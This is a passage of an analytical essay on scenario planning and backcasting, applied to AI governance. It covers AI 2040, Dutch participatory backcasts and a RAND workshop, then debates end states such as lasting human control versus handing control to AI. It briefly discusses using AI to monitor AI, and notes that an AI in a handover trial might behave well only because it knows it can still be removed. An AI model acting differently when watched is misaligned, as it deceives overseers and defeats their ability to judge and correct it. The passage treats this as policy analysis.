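combinations. The team discarded the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The new set uses a similar method with six uncertainties. Nobody chose the five because they were likely or desirable, so a minister who reads "Take-Off" as the government's forecast, or "Augmented Growth" as its ambition, has misread both. The report does contain forecasts, though. Its main findings include the flat statement that AI capabilities will continue to increase, which is the kind of thing that Shell's planners would have treated as already determined.

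*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is also exploratory but treats policy differently. CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations. One condition is that at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agree to binding restrictions on AI models above some threshold. This is very close to the end state our imaginary government wants. CFG varies this condition to see what else changes, whereas the government would hold it fixed and ask how to get there. A reader therefore can't tell whether a scenario is exploratory or normative just from the events in it.

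Exploratory scenarios also involve choices about what to show. *Scenarios in Computing Research* quotes the futures researcher Cynthia Selin, who wrote that "in the end scenarios are always selective and political". CFG, for example, left out futures with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) but no large-scale misuse, because it thought futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it thought the others unlikely. A reader who estimated the chance of misuse by counting scenarios would therefore get far too high a figure.

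### AI 2040, a mixed case

AI 2040 belongs to more than one type. AI Futures Project describes it as "a detailed forecast and recommendation". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the world delays it until 2040. The authors call this plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and say it is not their best guess about the future. But they do predict what would happen if governments adopted it.

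The first half of AI Futures Project's scenario is a transforming scenario. The group thinks that competition between companies and countries prevents any one of them from slowing down, so it proposes a new arrangement between governments. The second half is a what-if scenario, in which the group predicts the effects of adopting that arrangement. Reilly and Willenbockel call normative scenarios the least predictive type, but AI Futures Project is trying to use one to make a prediction.

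Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to combine the three types, and suggest classifying each one by how predictive, exploratory and normative it is. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) finds that the mix in energy scenarios depends on who writes them. Those that government agencies commission are mostly predictive, and stay close to political consensus to be credible.

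A single story doesn't show where one type of scenario ends and another begins. A consultant whom AI Futures Project had hired to find weaknesses in the scenario calls it an optimistic forecast. The authors leave out futures they consider implausible or undesirable, so readers can't tell whether an event is there because the authors want it, because they expect it, or because the story would be unrealistic without some bad news.

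The critic's main example is the ending, in which humanity hands control of the world to AI systems in 2040. This might be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of several good ones, or the one they think they can persuade people to aim for. Someone who wants a slower handover would argue with them differently in each case. If they think a slower handover is better but politically impossible, the disagreement is about politics. If they think 2040 is the right time, the disagreement is about values or how far people should trust AI by then.

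The authors say at the front that they recommend the plan and predict its effects. They wrote a story because they believe that most AI policy proposals fail when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of their success, and they wanted to test their own proposal this way. They also publish supplements under headings such as "Plan A Policies" and "Speculative Analysis".

This answers part of the objection, because readers now know how to interpret the deal itself and, say, the economic growth that follows it. But governments keep making decisions for eleven years after the deal, and each decision, including the handover, is both an effect of the plan and a further step in carrying it out. Readers can't tell from the label at the front whether the handover is a recommendation, a prediction or both.

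A better set of labels would answer two questions about each major event: do the authors want it, and do they expect it, given what has already happened in the story? Some of the answers follow from what AI Futures Project has said:

| Event in AI 2040 | Do the authors want it? | Do they expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies race before the deal | No | Yes |
| The United States and China make a deal | Yes | No |
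| The deal comes only just in time | Presumably not | Unclear |
| The deal happens in 2029 in particular | They want something like it soon | No, they needed a date for the story |
| Humanity hands over control in 2040 | Unclear | Unclear |

The authors could give each event they expect a probability, conditional on the earlier ones. For the decisions they want, they could name who has to make them and say what they would choose if politics were no obstacle. The critic had suggested a simpler change, removing every date after the deal, because the right pace would depend on things nobody can foresee, such as progress in alignment research and how citizens vote.

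Labels like these would also help readers see which parts of the scenario they can check against events. The race before the deal is a plain prediction, which anyone can compare with the news. The predicted effects of the deal are harder to check, because if the two countries never make one, they will be neither right nor wrong. Lovins's pathway is in the same position because the United States never followed it.

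## Participatory backcasting in the Netherlands and Sweden

Robinson's outline of backcasting begins with choosing a goal but does not specify who should choose it. In the early energy studies, the analysts usually chose it themselves and addressed their results to governments. Dutch planners began to involve *stakeholders* in the early 1990s, according to Quist and Vergragt's *Past and future backcasting* (2006). Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) define stakeholders as the people and organisations that can influence a development or be influenced by it. For a backcast about food, they include food companies, ministries, researchers, farmers and consumer groups.

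The planners did this mainly because analysts can't carry out their own plans, a problem Damsø and colleagues later ran into in Zealand. A food company that helps choose the end state may be more willing to pay for the research that leads there. It also knows things about factories and customers that the analysts don't. Dreborg's further reason was that people's ideas of what is possible can block change, so a study has to reach everyone whose ideas matter, from political parties to companies.

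Participation also changes what counts as success. *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) keeps Robinson's questions about feasibility and policy and adds goals for the participants, who should learn from each other, agree on what to do next, and then do it. Dutch teams therefore held workshops and added steps at the end for making agreements and starting research. If stakeholders then act, they show that somebody is willing to take at least the first steps, which the calculations for Zealand couldn't show.

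Planners have put less effort into working backward, the step that gives backcasting its name. Of the four versions Quist compares, two have no separate step for this, and the other two have one but no specified methods for it.

### Backcasting from principles

One Swedish version fixes the goals in advance and asks participants how to meet them. Holmberg and Robèrt describe this version, known as The Natural Step, as a way for companies to plan for sustainability. A company doesn't start with a picture of one particular future. It starts with four *system conditions* that any acceptable future has to meet, hence the name "backcasting from principles". In Quist's summary, the conditions are:

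1. decreasing use of resources;
2. diminishing emissions;
3. protection of biodiversity and ecosystems;
4. fair and efficient use of resources.

The company then works out what the conditions mean for its own business, compares its present activities with them, imagines a future in which it meets them, and finally looks for strategies to get there. Senior managers commit themselves first and then consult employees at every level.

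IKEA, the Scandic hotel chain and the carpet maker Interface have all used the method. In the first step, a carpet maker might set a rule to use less fibre made from oil. In the second, staff would trace materials from supplier to customer to see where the company breaks the rule. In the third, employees might suggest a new business, such as leasing carpets and recycling them when they wear out, and in the fourth, managers would plan how to build it up.

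Principles are attractive because people can agree on them while disagreeing about almost everything else. The government that wants to limit training runs might get its rivals to accept that no country should be able to exceed the limit in secret, long before they could agree on who inspects whose data centres. But a principle such as "decreasing use of resources" has no date or amount, and somebody has to add these to derive milestones. Without them, a company could use slightly less every year and never find out that it was going too slowly.

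### The Dutch programme and its factor of 20

The Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme, which ran from 1993 to 2001, started with a number. Officials at the environment ministry used a standard formula,

$$I = P \times A \times T,$$

where \(I\) is total environmental damage, \(P\) is population, \(A\) is wealth per person and \(T\) is the damage done per unit of wealth. They assumed that over 50 years the population would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 and wealth by a factor of 4 to 8, and that total damage should stay the same or halve. The damage per unit then has to fall by a factor of between

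$$\frac{1.5 \times 4}{1} = 6 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2 \times 8}{0.5} = 32.$$

The officials put the factor at 10 to 30 and settled on 20. They expected existing policies to achieve a factor of 2 to 5.

The officials may have counted population growth twice. According to Quist, the growth in wealth they assumed corresponds to growth in world GDP of 2.5% to 4.5% a year. World GDP already reflects population growth, so if they meant world GDP, the range should have been 4 to 16. Leo Jansen, the programme's first director, told Quist that the factor of 20 was partly a metaphor for the size of the change. That is a reasonable use for it, but the project teams also used it as a test that new technologies had to pass.

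Most stakeholders had no say in this target. Before any project began, the programme had set the factor of 20, a horizon of about 40 years and a focus on basic needs such as food and water. Only senior people at the ministries and some leading companies had approved these choices. Participants in each project were left to decide what a future that met the target would look like.

Each project had seven steps. In the first three, a team studied how people currently met a need, described a sustainable way to meet it, and worked backward to set out alternative solutions. It then explored the options and their bottlenecks, and made an action plan from the options it chose. In the last two steps, the participants agreed to cooperate and began the research. The programme ran about fifteen projects, on subjects including laundry, underground freight and the renewal of Rotterdam.

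### Novel Protein Foods

The best-documented project looked for alternatives to meat. Dutch livestock farming produced a great deal of manure, used land at home and abroad to grow feed, and turned plant protein into meat inefficiently. The programme's 1992 proposal suggested developing a meat-like product, perhaps from animal tissue grown in a laboratory. Some members of the national council for agricultural research objected because they wanted to make livestock farming more profitable. They accepted the project after long discussions, and after its organisers renamed it from "alternative protein sources" to the more neutral "Novel Protein Foods".

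Three ministries and two companies, Unilever and Gist-brocades, paid for the project, and about 30 researchers from nine institutes took part. They began with fifteen broad categories of protein and processing technology, and soon dropped laboratory-grown tissue because it needed too much energy and was too early in development. From the rest they defined 18 possible foods, then chose seven to compare with pork. They concluded that these foods would have an environmental burden 10 to 30 times lower than pork's and would appeal to both consumers and producers. The environmental estimate could rest on calculations, but the claim about consumers was more speculative because the researchers hadn't made any of the foods.

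The end state was that these foods would replace 40% of Dutch meat consumption by 2035. (The TU Delft slides give the year as 2040.) The figure seems to have come from a forecast. Experts extrapolated trends and expected that in 40 years fresh cuts such as steak would make up only 25% of the market, leaving 75% for processed products such as sausages and mince. The team thought that novel foods as good as meat could take half of the processed products and none of the steak:

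$$0.5 \times 0.75 \approx 0.38.$$

So the 40% was more an estimate of the most that could happen than a statement of what anybody wanted. The team also set a milestone of 5% by 2005. Many participants doubted the 40% but thought the 5% would be easy.

The team worked backward from 40% and found that food technology would have to improve considerably, people would have to think differently about meat, and the meat industry would have to shrink while new supply chains grew. It drew up seven groups of short-term actions, ranging from consumer research to regulation.

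Stakeholders' influence on this work is less clear. A few scientists, officials and research managers had considerable influence in the first interviews, when the topic was still open. Later the team held three workshops with a wider group that included the supermarket chain Albert Heijn and several consumer and environmental organisations. But the team made only limited use of their comments, because it was more interested in winning their commitment.

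### What the projects had led to

In 2004 and 2005, Quist studied what had become of three Dutch backcasts, using documents and interviews with people who had taken part or had since worked on related projects. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011) returned to the subject in a journal article, *The impact and spinn-off of participatory backcasting*. One of the three cases was Novel Protein Foods. Another, from the same programme, was about how to combine farming with nature, recreation and water management in the countryside. The third, part of a European research project, was about how households shop, cook and eat.

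| | Novel Protein Foods | Rural land use | Household nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993–96 | 1994–97 | 1998–2000 |
| Budget | About €2 million | About €2 million | About €200,000 |
| Futures developed in detail | One | One | Three |
| Who had most influence on content | Small groups of key participants | Small groups of key participants | All participants |
| Backing from senior managers | Yes | Yes | No |
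| People who championed the vision | Two | Two | None |
| Later activity | Substantial | Substantial | Very limited |

The protein project was followed by Profetas, a research programme that ran from 1999 to 2004, involved nearly 50 people and cost about 3 million guilders, most of it public money. The chemicals company DSM worked on a food ingredient made from mould, but postponed its launch in 2004 when a supermarket price war made meat very cheap. The land-use project led to a programme around the town of Winterswijk, and planners wrote some of its principles into a regional plan. After the household project, participants applied for money to continue, but the funders turned them down and the three visions faded away.

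Even the two successful projects had changed little outside research and a few small markets. Meat alternatives of all kinds still had less than 5% of the Dutch market, missing the milestone that participants had thought easy. The Ministry of Agriculture had also withdrawn its support for novel proteins, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important.

The end state had also changed. The Profetas researchers gave up the 40% target and concentrated on green peas. Everyone still believed that protein foods from sources other than meat would be important in future diets. Quist considers this mixture of a stable core and adjustable details a strength, since it let new participants fit the vision to their own interests. But it also made the vision less useful for backcasting, because nobody can work backward from a goal as vague as "important" or find out that it is unattainable.

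Quist associates lasting effects with a single vision, support from senior managers, and people who promoted the idea among their contacts. It also helped if participants contributed money or research time and came to see the problem in compatible ways. Luck mattered too, since Profetas depended on the Dutch research council deciding at about the right time to fund a large interdisciplinary environmental programme.

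Giving all participants more influence did not lead to more follow-up. Organisers kept control of the process in all three cases, but the household project gave all its participants a large say in the content, and it achieved the least. This result casts some doubt on the idea that people will carry out a plan if they helped choose its goal, though the household project also had a tenth of the money.

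The three cases can't separate these explanations, because the household project differed from the other two in almost every respect. Quist acknowledges that the evidence doesn't allow a ranking of the factors. Some of them may also be symptoms of success rather than causes. For example, a company that helps pay for a backcast on meat alternatives is probably already interested in selling them.

The cases also don't show what would have happened without a backcast. Sales of meat alternatives were already growing in the early 1990s, and several small producers carried on without paying attention to the project. In 2005 the dairy company Campina launched a meat alternative called Valess with a €3 million marketing campaign. An independent cook had invented Valess and sold Campina the patent. Someone from Campina had attended the project's first workshop, but Quist could not confirm any connection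 between the workshop and the product.

The best evidence that the project influenced Dutch research is that Quist found no comparable research programme in other countries, although countries differ in many other ways. A better test might compare the possible topics on the programme's 1992 list that became projects with those that did not. If the topics that never became projects had attracted just as much research and investment ten years later, the backcasts probably made little difference.

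How often such projects succeed is also unknown. Quist chose three of roughly 25 Dutch backcasts partly because their results differed, which is sensible for studying causes but doesn't show what result is typical. Quist had been a junior member of the protein project's team, and his fellow researcher Vergragt had helped write the proposal for the whole programme. They therefore knew the projects unusually well, but they also had some reason to hope that the projects had mattered.

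### A workshop on AI

On 12 June 2024 the American research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute held a one-day backcasting workshop on AI in Washington. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) describe it as a pilot. They worried that AI might change society so much that participants would have trouble imagining the result. They thought history could keep speculation realistic and remind people how different the past was from the present.

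The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with RAND or the institute. They split into two groups, and each group received a description of a good future in 2045:

- In "Rising Choir", people govern themselves through an open-source AI tool that collects and combines the opinions of billions. There are two humanoid robots for every person, and the world economy is twenty times its present size.
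- In "The Singularis", people with AI implants live in harmony with people who have none, and everybody works about ten hours a week.

The organisers asked each group to imagine that it had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how this future came about. They asked what people had done between 2025 and 2030, what happened next, and what the surprises were. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed a representative of each group as if for a story about the book.

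Over lunch the participants heard about three episodes from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The first was about machines that replaced workers, the second about electricity and the investment bubbles that came with new technologies, and the third about the great American monopolies. Both groups then revised their stories.

In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly disputed its scenario. Its members doubted that a radically decentralised tool would emerge when large companies control most AI, and they questioned the economic growth, which would have to average about 16% a year from 2025. The Singularis group did produce a pathway, in which patients with chronic illnesses would ask for AI implants, regulators would approve the implants as treatments, and these treatments would gradually begin to give people abilities that no one has now.

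The afternoon discussions were broader. One group considered how twentieth-century institutions might have to change. The other discussed how governments could regulate AI with so few experts of their own, and how large companies might use licensing rules to keep out competitors. At the end, the participants talked about monopolies, public research funding and international cooperation. These are sensible concerns, but a group could have reached them without imagining 2045. The proceedings also contain no dated milestones leading from the present to either future.

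Lempert and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to how the end state was chosen. Participants in earlier RAND exercises already shared a goal, such as ending traffic deaths, or wrote their own scenarios. In this workshop, the participants had no agreed idea of a good future with AI and no time to develop one, so the organisers supplied it. People given someone else's end state may well spend their time disputing it. The organisers recommend letting participants write the scenarios next time, even if the workshop then takes two days. They would also like more detailed scenarios, backed by data, and a wider range of people.

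The organisers believe the historical cases helped shift the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate this. Participants may instead have run out of objections by lunchtime or found the task easier the second time. The choice of cases could also matter, because all three concerned technologies that people operated. This makes it easy to think of parallels about jobs and monopolies but harder to think about AI that acts on its own. To test the effect of the cases, the organisers suggest surveying participants before and after workshops and running some workshops without historical cases.

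## Specifying the end state of a safe AI transition

The participants in the RAND workshop had no agreed picture of a good future with AI, which is not unusual. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described what should come after it. Those who have tried disagree even about whether people should still be in charge at the end. In November 2026, the heads of AI companies began to quarrel about this in public.

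### What an end state needs

Planners can work backward only from an end state definite enough to make some earlier steps necessary. That takes four things:

1. Somebody can check whether the world has reached it.
2. It excludes some futures. If every future counts as success, no earlier step is necessary.
3. It has a date or a trigger, such as "before any company trains a model that can design its own successor". Otherwise no step can be late.
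4. It says whose values it serves, and so who decides when people disagree.

"AI that benefits humanity" fails on every count as a description of the end state. AI has already helped some people, so in a sense the world reached it years ago. The phrase excludes very little, since people might benefit from being ruled by a kindly AI or from using AI only to design drugs. It has no date. And "humanity" includes both patients who want faster progress and voters who want it slower.

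The end state could be specified this way: "From 1 January 2040, no AI system makes decisions for a whole country unless the country's elected legislature has authorised it and can withdraw it within 30 days." Inspectors could check this by holding a drill in which a legislature withdraws a system and human officials take over. The condition excludes rule by AI, even benevolent AI, and rule by a company through its AI. It serves the values of voters, as their legislatures interpret them. It also implies a milestone, which is that each country keeps training officials to do the work, because they can take over only if some of them still know how.

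This version also has a problem under the fourth requirement, because a government that doesn't answer to an elected legislature couldn't sign up to it. Changing "elected legislature" to "government" would let more countries join, but the end state would then serve whoever happens to govern.

An end state can meet all four requirements for a backcasting target and still be terrible. One example is "By 2035 one company owns every data centre and runs them for its shareholders."

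Many hopeful descriptions of AI's future were never meant for planning. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rudolf and Florence imagine AI that files people's taxes, household robots, AI negotiators that help countries avoid wars, cures for fatal diseases, and enough wealth for everyone to spend their time on art or sport. They succeed in their aim of showing what people could hope for, but they set no dates or tests, and a planner couldn't tell from the essay which benefits are essential or which to give up if two conflict.

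### Six success stories from 2022

Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues made an earlier attempt in *What success looks like* (2022). They had noticed that writers on AI safety described many ways to fail and few ways to succeed, so they sketched six routes by which the arrival of transformative AI might go well:

- Alignment turns out to be easy.
- Companies and regulators combine many imperfect safeguards.
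- A trading AI causes a stock market crash, and governments respond with strict rules.
- The first transformative system happens to be aligned, by luck.
- The United States and China agree to restrict development.
- A government project gets so far ahead that it can afford to be careful.

They thought the crash was somewhat unlikely, but more likely than easy alignment or the combined safeguards. They considered a ban on potentially transformative AI "extraordinarily unlikely to succeed" at the time.

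Hobbhahn and colleagues describe six stories that they count as success. The stories differ in how people avoid losing control to a misaligned AI, and they leave the end state mostly open. In the story about combined safeguards, people can still switch the systems off ten years after transformative AI arrives. In the story about luck, the operators use their trustworthy AI to work out how to align later ones, and it's unclear whether anyone could overrule those later systems.

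They also listed "catalysts", factors that might make success more likely, such as treaties, auditing firms and protection for whistleblowers. Several of these would help in more than one story, so they are sensible to support when the future is very uncertain. Unlike milestones, catalysts such as auditing firms may be useful without being necessary, and the list doesn't specify when they would have to exist. It also offers little help to people who already have an aligned AI and disagree about how much power to give it, the disagreement that surfaced in 2026.

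### Keeping options open

One proposed end state is a world that is safe but has left the bigger choices for later. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this safety *existential security*, meaning that the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects is low and stays low. Ord and MacAskill have promoted a "long reflection" in such a world, a stable period in which people debate what a good life is and what the best society would be.

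MacAskill's more general target is *viatopia*, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Forethought contrasts it with two alternatives. The first is utopianism, which means picking an ideal society and aiming for it. Past utopias, starting with Plato's, mostly look dreadful to later generations, and today's would probably fare no better. The second, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to fix the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need a way to rank them. For example, they might have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and more secure.

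MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls to describe viatopia without describing the best future. Rawls's *primary goods* are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that a society might have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time.

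As defined, viatopia fails the first requirement. Nobody can check whether a society is on track for a near-best future without knowing roughly what that future is, and MacAskill's main argument is that nobody knows this. The list of conditions, which MacAskill calls provisional, helps. It works like The Natural Step's system conditions and has the same weakness, since someone has to define "very low" risk as a number and then estimate the risk. Establishing that better arguments are winning would be even harder.

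Charbel Raphael, another forum writer, proposes principles that every organisation building superintelligence should sign, including no irreversible lock-in, no dangerous concentration of power, and reversibility. These look easier to check than the quality of a society's debates, which could take decades to judge, because a breach is a specific event that an inspector can notice, such as a government giving an AI instructions nobody can change.

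### Lasting human control

Others want people to stay in charge permanently. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* develop a version of this future based on *tool AI*, systems that carry out the tasks people set and leave the larger decisions to people.

OpenAI would go further and build superintelligence, within limits. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, says that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards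 before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's reason for limiting even a perfectly aligned AI: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

This is much closer to a usable end state than "AI that benefits humanity". It excludes some futures, and it has a trigger of sorts, because the first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also suggests a measure, called perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities \(p_1, \dots, p_N\), its perplexity is

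$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower. An outsider with access to the model and an agreed text could check the score. But perplexity doesn't measure how much more capable than people a model is or whether people can monitor it, so someone would first have to establish how it relates to both. As Constantin points out, OpenAI also hasn't proposed where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

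Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that any middle course is stable. His *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) discusses Boaz Barak's proposal that people could stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to handing over control is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he's right, OpenAI's end state is unattainable, and anyone who wants lasting human control has to choose something like tool AI.

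### Handing over to trusted AI

In a handover, people give AI systems the final say over decisions that human institutions now make. AI 2040 ends with a handover. Mills (2026) sets out the case for one in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

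The comparison works better for driving than for government. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and regulators can count crashes over millions of journeys and take a dangerous car off the road. But people disagree about what a government should achieve, there would be only one complete handover to learn from, and nobody would have the power to reverse it if it went badly.

Some people who expect humanity to hand over control to AI don't much want that outcome. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI developer who thought that a hopefully benevolent AI would end up ruling everyone. The employee called this "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everybody dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the industry's acceptance of such a future a "silent consensus" and says people share this view because they think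 the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

A belief that an outcome is inevitable is a forecast, and it gives nobody a reason to make that outcome a target. Someone who expects a handover but dislikes it has more reason than most to backcast from a different end state, if only to find out which step looks impossible.

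### Waystations

Planners can also decline to choose a final state and aim for a *waystation*, an intermediate condition worth reaching because it allows good further steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recommends thinking about AI safety in these terms. Viatopia is a very demanding waystation because it describes a whole society. A narrower one is the limit on training runs that our imaginary government wants by 2034. The limit would gain time, and the government could want it without a view on who should be in charge in 2100.

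A narrow waystation is easier to check, but its value depends on what people do next. If governments hold training runs below the threshold for ten years and nobody makes progress on alignment in that time, they will have reached the waystation but gained little beyond the delay.

### Where the paths part

Suppose four teams of planners each take one of these end states. The first three set 2040 as their target date, and the fourth keeps the government's limit for 2034. Much of their early work would be the same, since all of them need better alignment research and some way to find out what developers are doing. But each team would also need something that the others could do without:

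| End state | Milestone | Why the other teams can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Options kept open | By 2035, the major powers have agreed that every grant of power to an AI, and every ban on one, expires unless they renew it | The other teams can accept some permanent arrangements |
| Lasting human control | By 2035, inspectors enforce a ceiling on capability, even for models that have passed every alignment test | The other teams could let an AI they trust exceed the ceiling |
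| Handover | By 2038, AI systems have run one public function, such as setting interest rates, for three years without officials overruling them | The other teams don't need evidence that AI can govern unsupervised |
| A limit on training runs, as a waystation | By 2033, governments have agreed what evidence would justify lifting the limit, and who will judge it | The other teams either don't rely on this limit or don't plan to lift it |

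Some of these milestones conflict. A team that wants lasting human control would like the ceiling to be permanent, and a team that wants to keep options open would insist on an expiry date. The handover team's trial is exactly what the control team wants to prevent. (It's also weaker evidence than it looks. Officials could end the trial if it went badly, and the AI would presumably know that, so three good years wouldn't show how it would behave once nobody could remove it.)

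### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Executives at rival companies had been speaking against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

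Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". A 2024 essay by Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But Amodei also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions. As with the events in AI 2040, it matters whether the speaker wants an outcome or only expects it. Amodei expressed a preference in the remark about life-critical cases but only raised a possibility in the essay.

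Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products.

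Commentators disagreed about whether to believe this. Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

None of the executives has described a checkable end state, which makes it harder to tell how far they disagree. Suppose a legislature in 2040 passes an AI-written budget every year. The members vote freely and could reject it, but none of them understands it, and they have learned that rejecting it ends badly. The process is democratic and legitimate, and people are formally in control. But it is also close to the future that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears, in remarks Castro quotes, where people no longer understand the finance and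 politics that govern their lives. Amodei and Altman would both have to decide whether this counts as success. If it doesn't, they need a stricter condition, perhaps that human experts can explain the budget and write a workable alternative.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. In the letter, reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knows whether AI could eventually do this without any human involvement.

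Britain wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

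Planners could turn the second and third guardrails into milestones fairly easily by setting deadlines for incident reports and inspectors' access. The first needs a test, such as a surprise drill in which staff have to stop a running system. The fourth restates "AI that benefits humanity". Burnham is clearer than most about whose values count. He says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, though some G20 members are unlikely to accept that wording. The word "always" rules out a later handover, even to an AI that everyone trusts, so Britain has taken a side on a question MacAskill would leave open.

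### Deferring the choice

The best reason to defer is that nobody knows enough about the best future to aim straight for it. MacAskill makes this argument in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, and adds that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them. His essay compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. Deferring is also easier because the four teams share much of their early work, so they could start on it together without settling the argument.

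But deferral needs support like any other policy. *Viatopia and Buy-In* divides this problem into getting people to agree to reflect before making any large, irreversible change and getting them to act on the result. Most people don't spend much time thinking about the distant future, and a government that expects to win the race to superintelligence may see no reason to wait.

Waiting also does harm, and how much depends on estimates that people will dispute. Rudolf and Florence estimate that more than 50 million people die against their will each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by five years would lead to 25 million deaths. But if the delay cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. The one-tenth and one-point figures are invented for illustration. Somebody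 who thinks the reduction in risk is a tenth as large, or who also counts future generations, will reach a very different answer about whether to wait.

Deferral can also fail without anyone deciding to end it. MacAskill warns that without a positive vision, people may end up with whatever markets and rivalry between states produce. Companies and ministries could adopt AI one task at a time, each for good reasons, and stop training people to do the work. By 2035 they might have already handed over control without intending to. To prevent this, planners who defer the decision have to keep people able to run these organisations until it is made, which is a large part of what supporters of lasting human control are asking for now. Deferral therefore favours human control in the meantime, because people who keep control can still hand it over later but may be unable to get it back once they do.

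## Deriving milestones from an end state

A government that wants a limit on training runs by 2034 could achieve it through a treaty among many states or a deal between the two or three states that own most of the chips. Working backward along each path gives a list of milestones, and some milestones appear on both lists. Those are the best ones to start with, because the government will need them whichever path it takes.

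### Necessary and path-specific milestones

A milestone is *necessary* if every path to the end state passes through it, and *path-specific* if some path avoids it. For example, a way to check compliance is necessary, because either a treaty or a deal would achieve little without one. Ratification by fifty parliaments is path-specific, because a deal between three states wouldn't need it.

Automated planning, the branch of computer science in which programs work out sequences of actions, has an exact version of this idea. A *landmark* is a condition that is true at some point in every valid plan from the starting state to the goal. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) also defines compound landmarks. A *conjunctive* landmark is a set of facts that must all be true together, such as "equipment in place and inspectors ready". A *disjunctive* landmark is a set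 of facts of which at least one must be true at some point, such as "a treaty or a deal".

People can find landmarks with the procedure that programs use. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes one that starts at the goal, lists every action that could achieve it for the first time, and keeps the requirements that all those actions share. It then repeats this for each shared requirement. In the example, a treaty requires an agreed text, ratification and a way to check compliance. A deal requires the consent of a few leaders and a way to check compliance. A way to check compliance is necessary because both actions require it. One of the two actions has to happen, so "ratification or the leaders' consent" is a disjunctive landmark.

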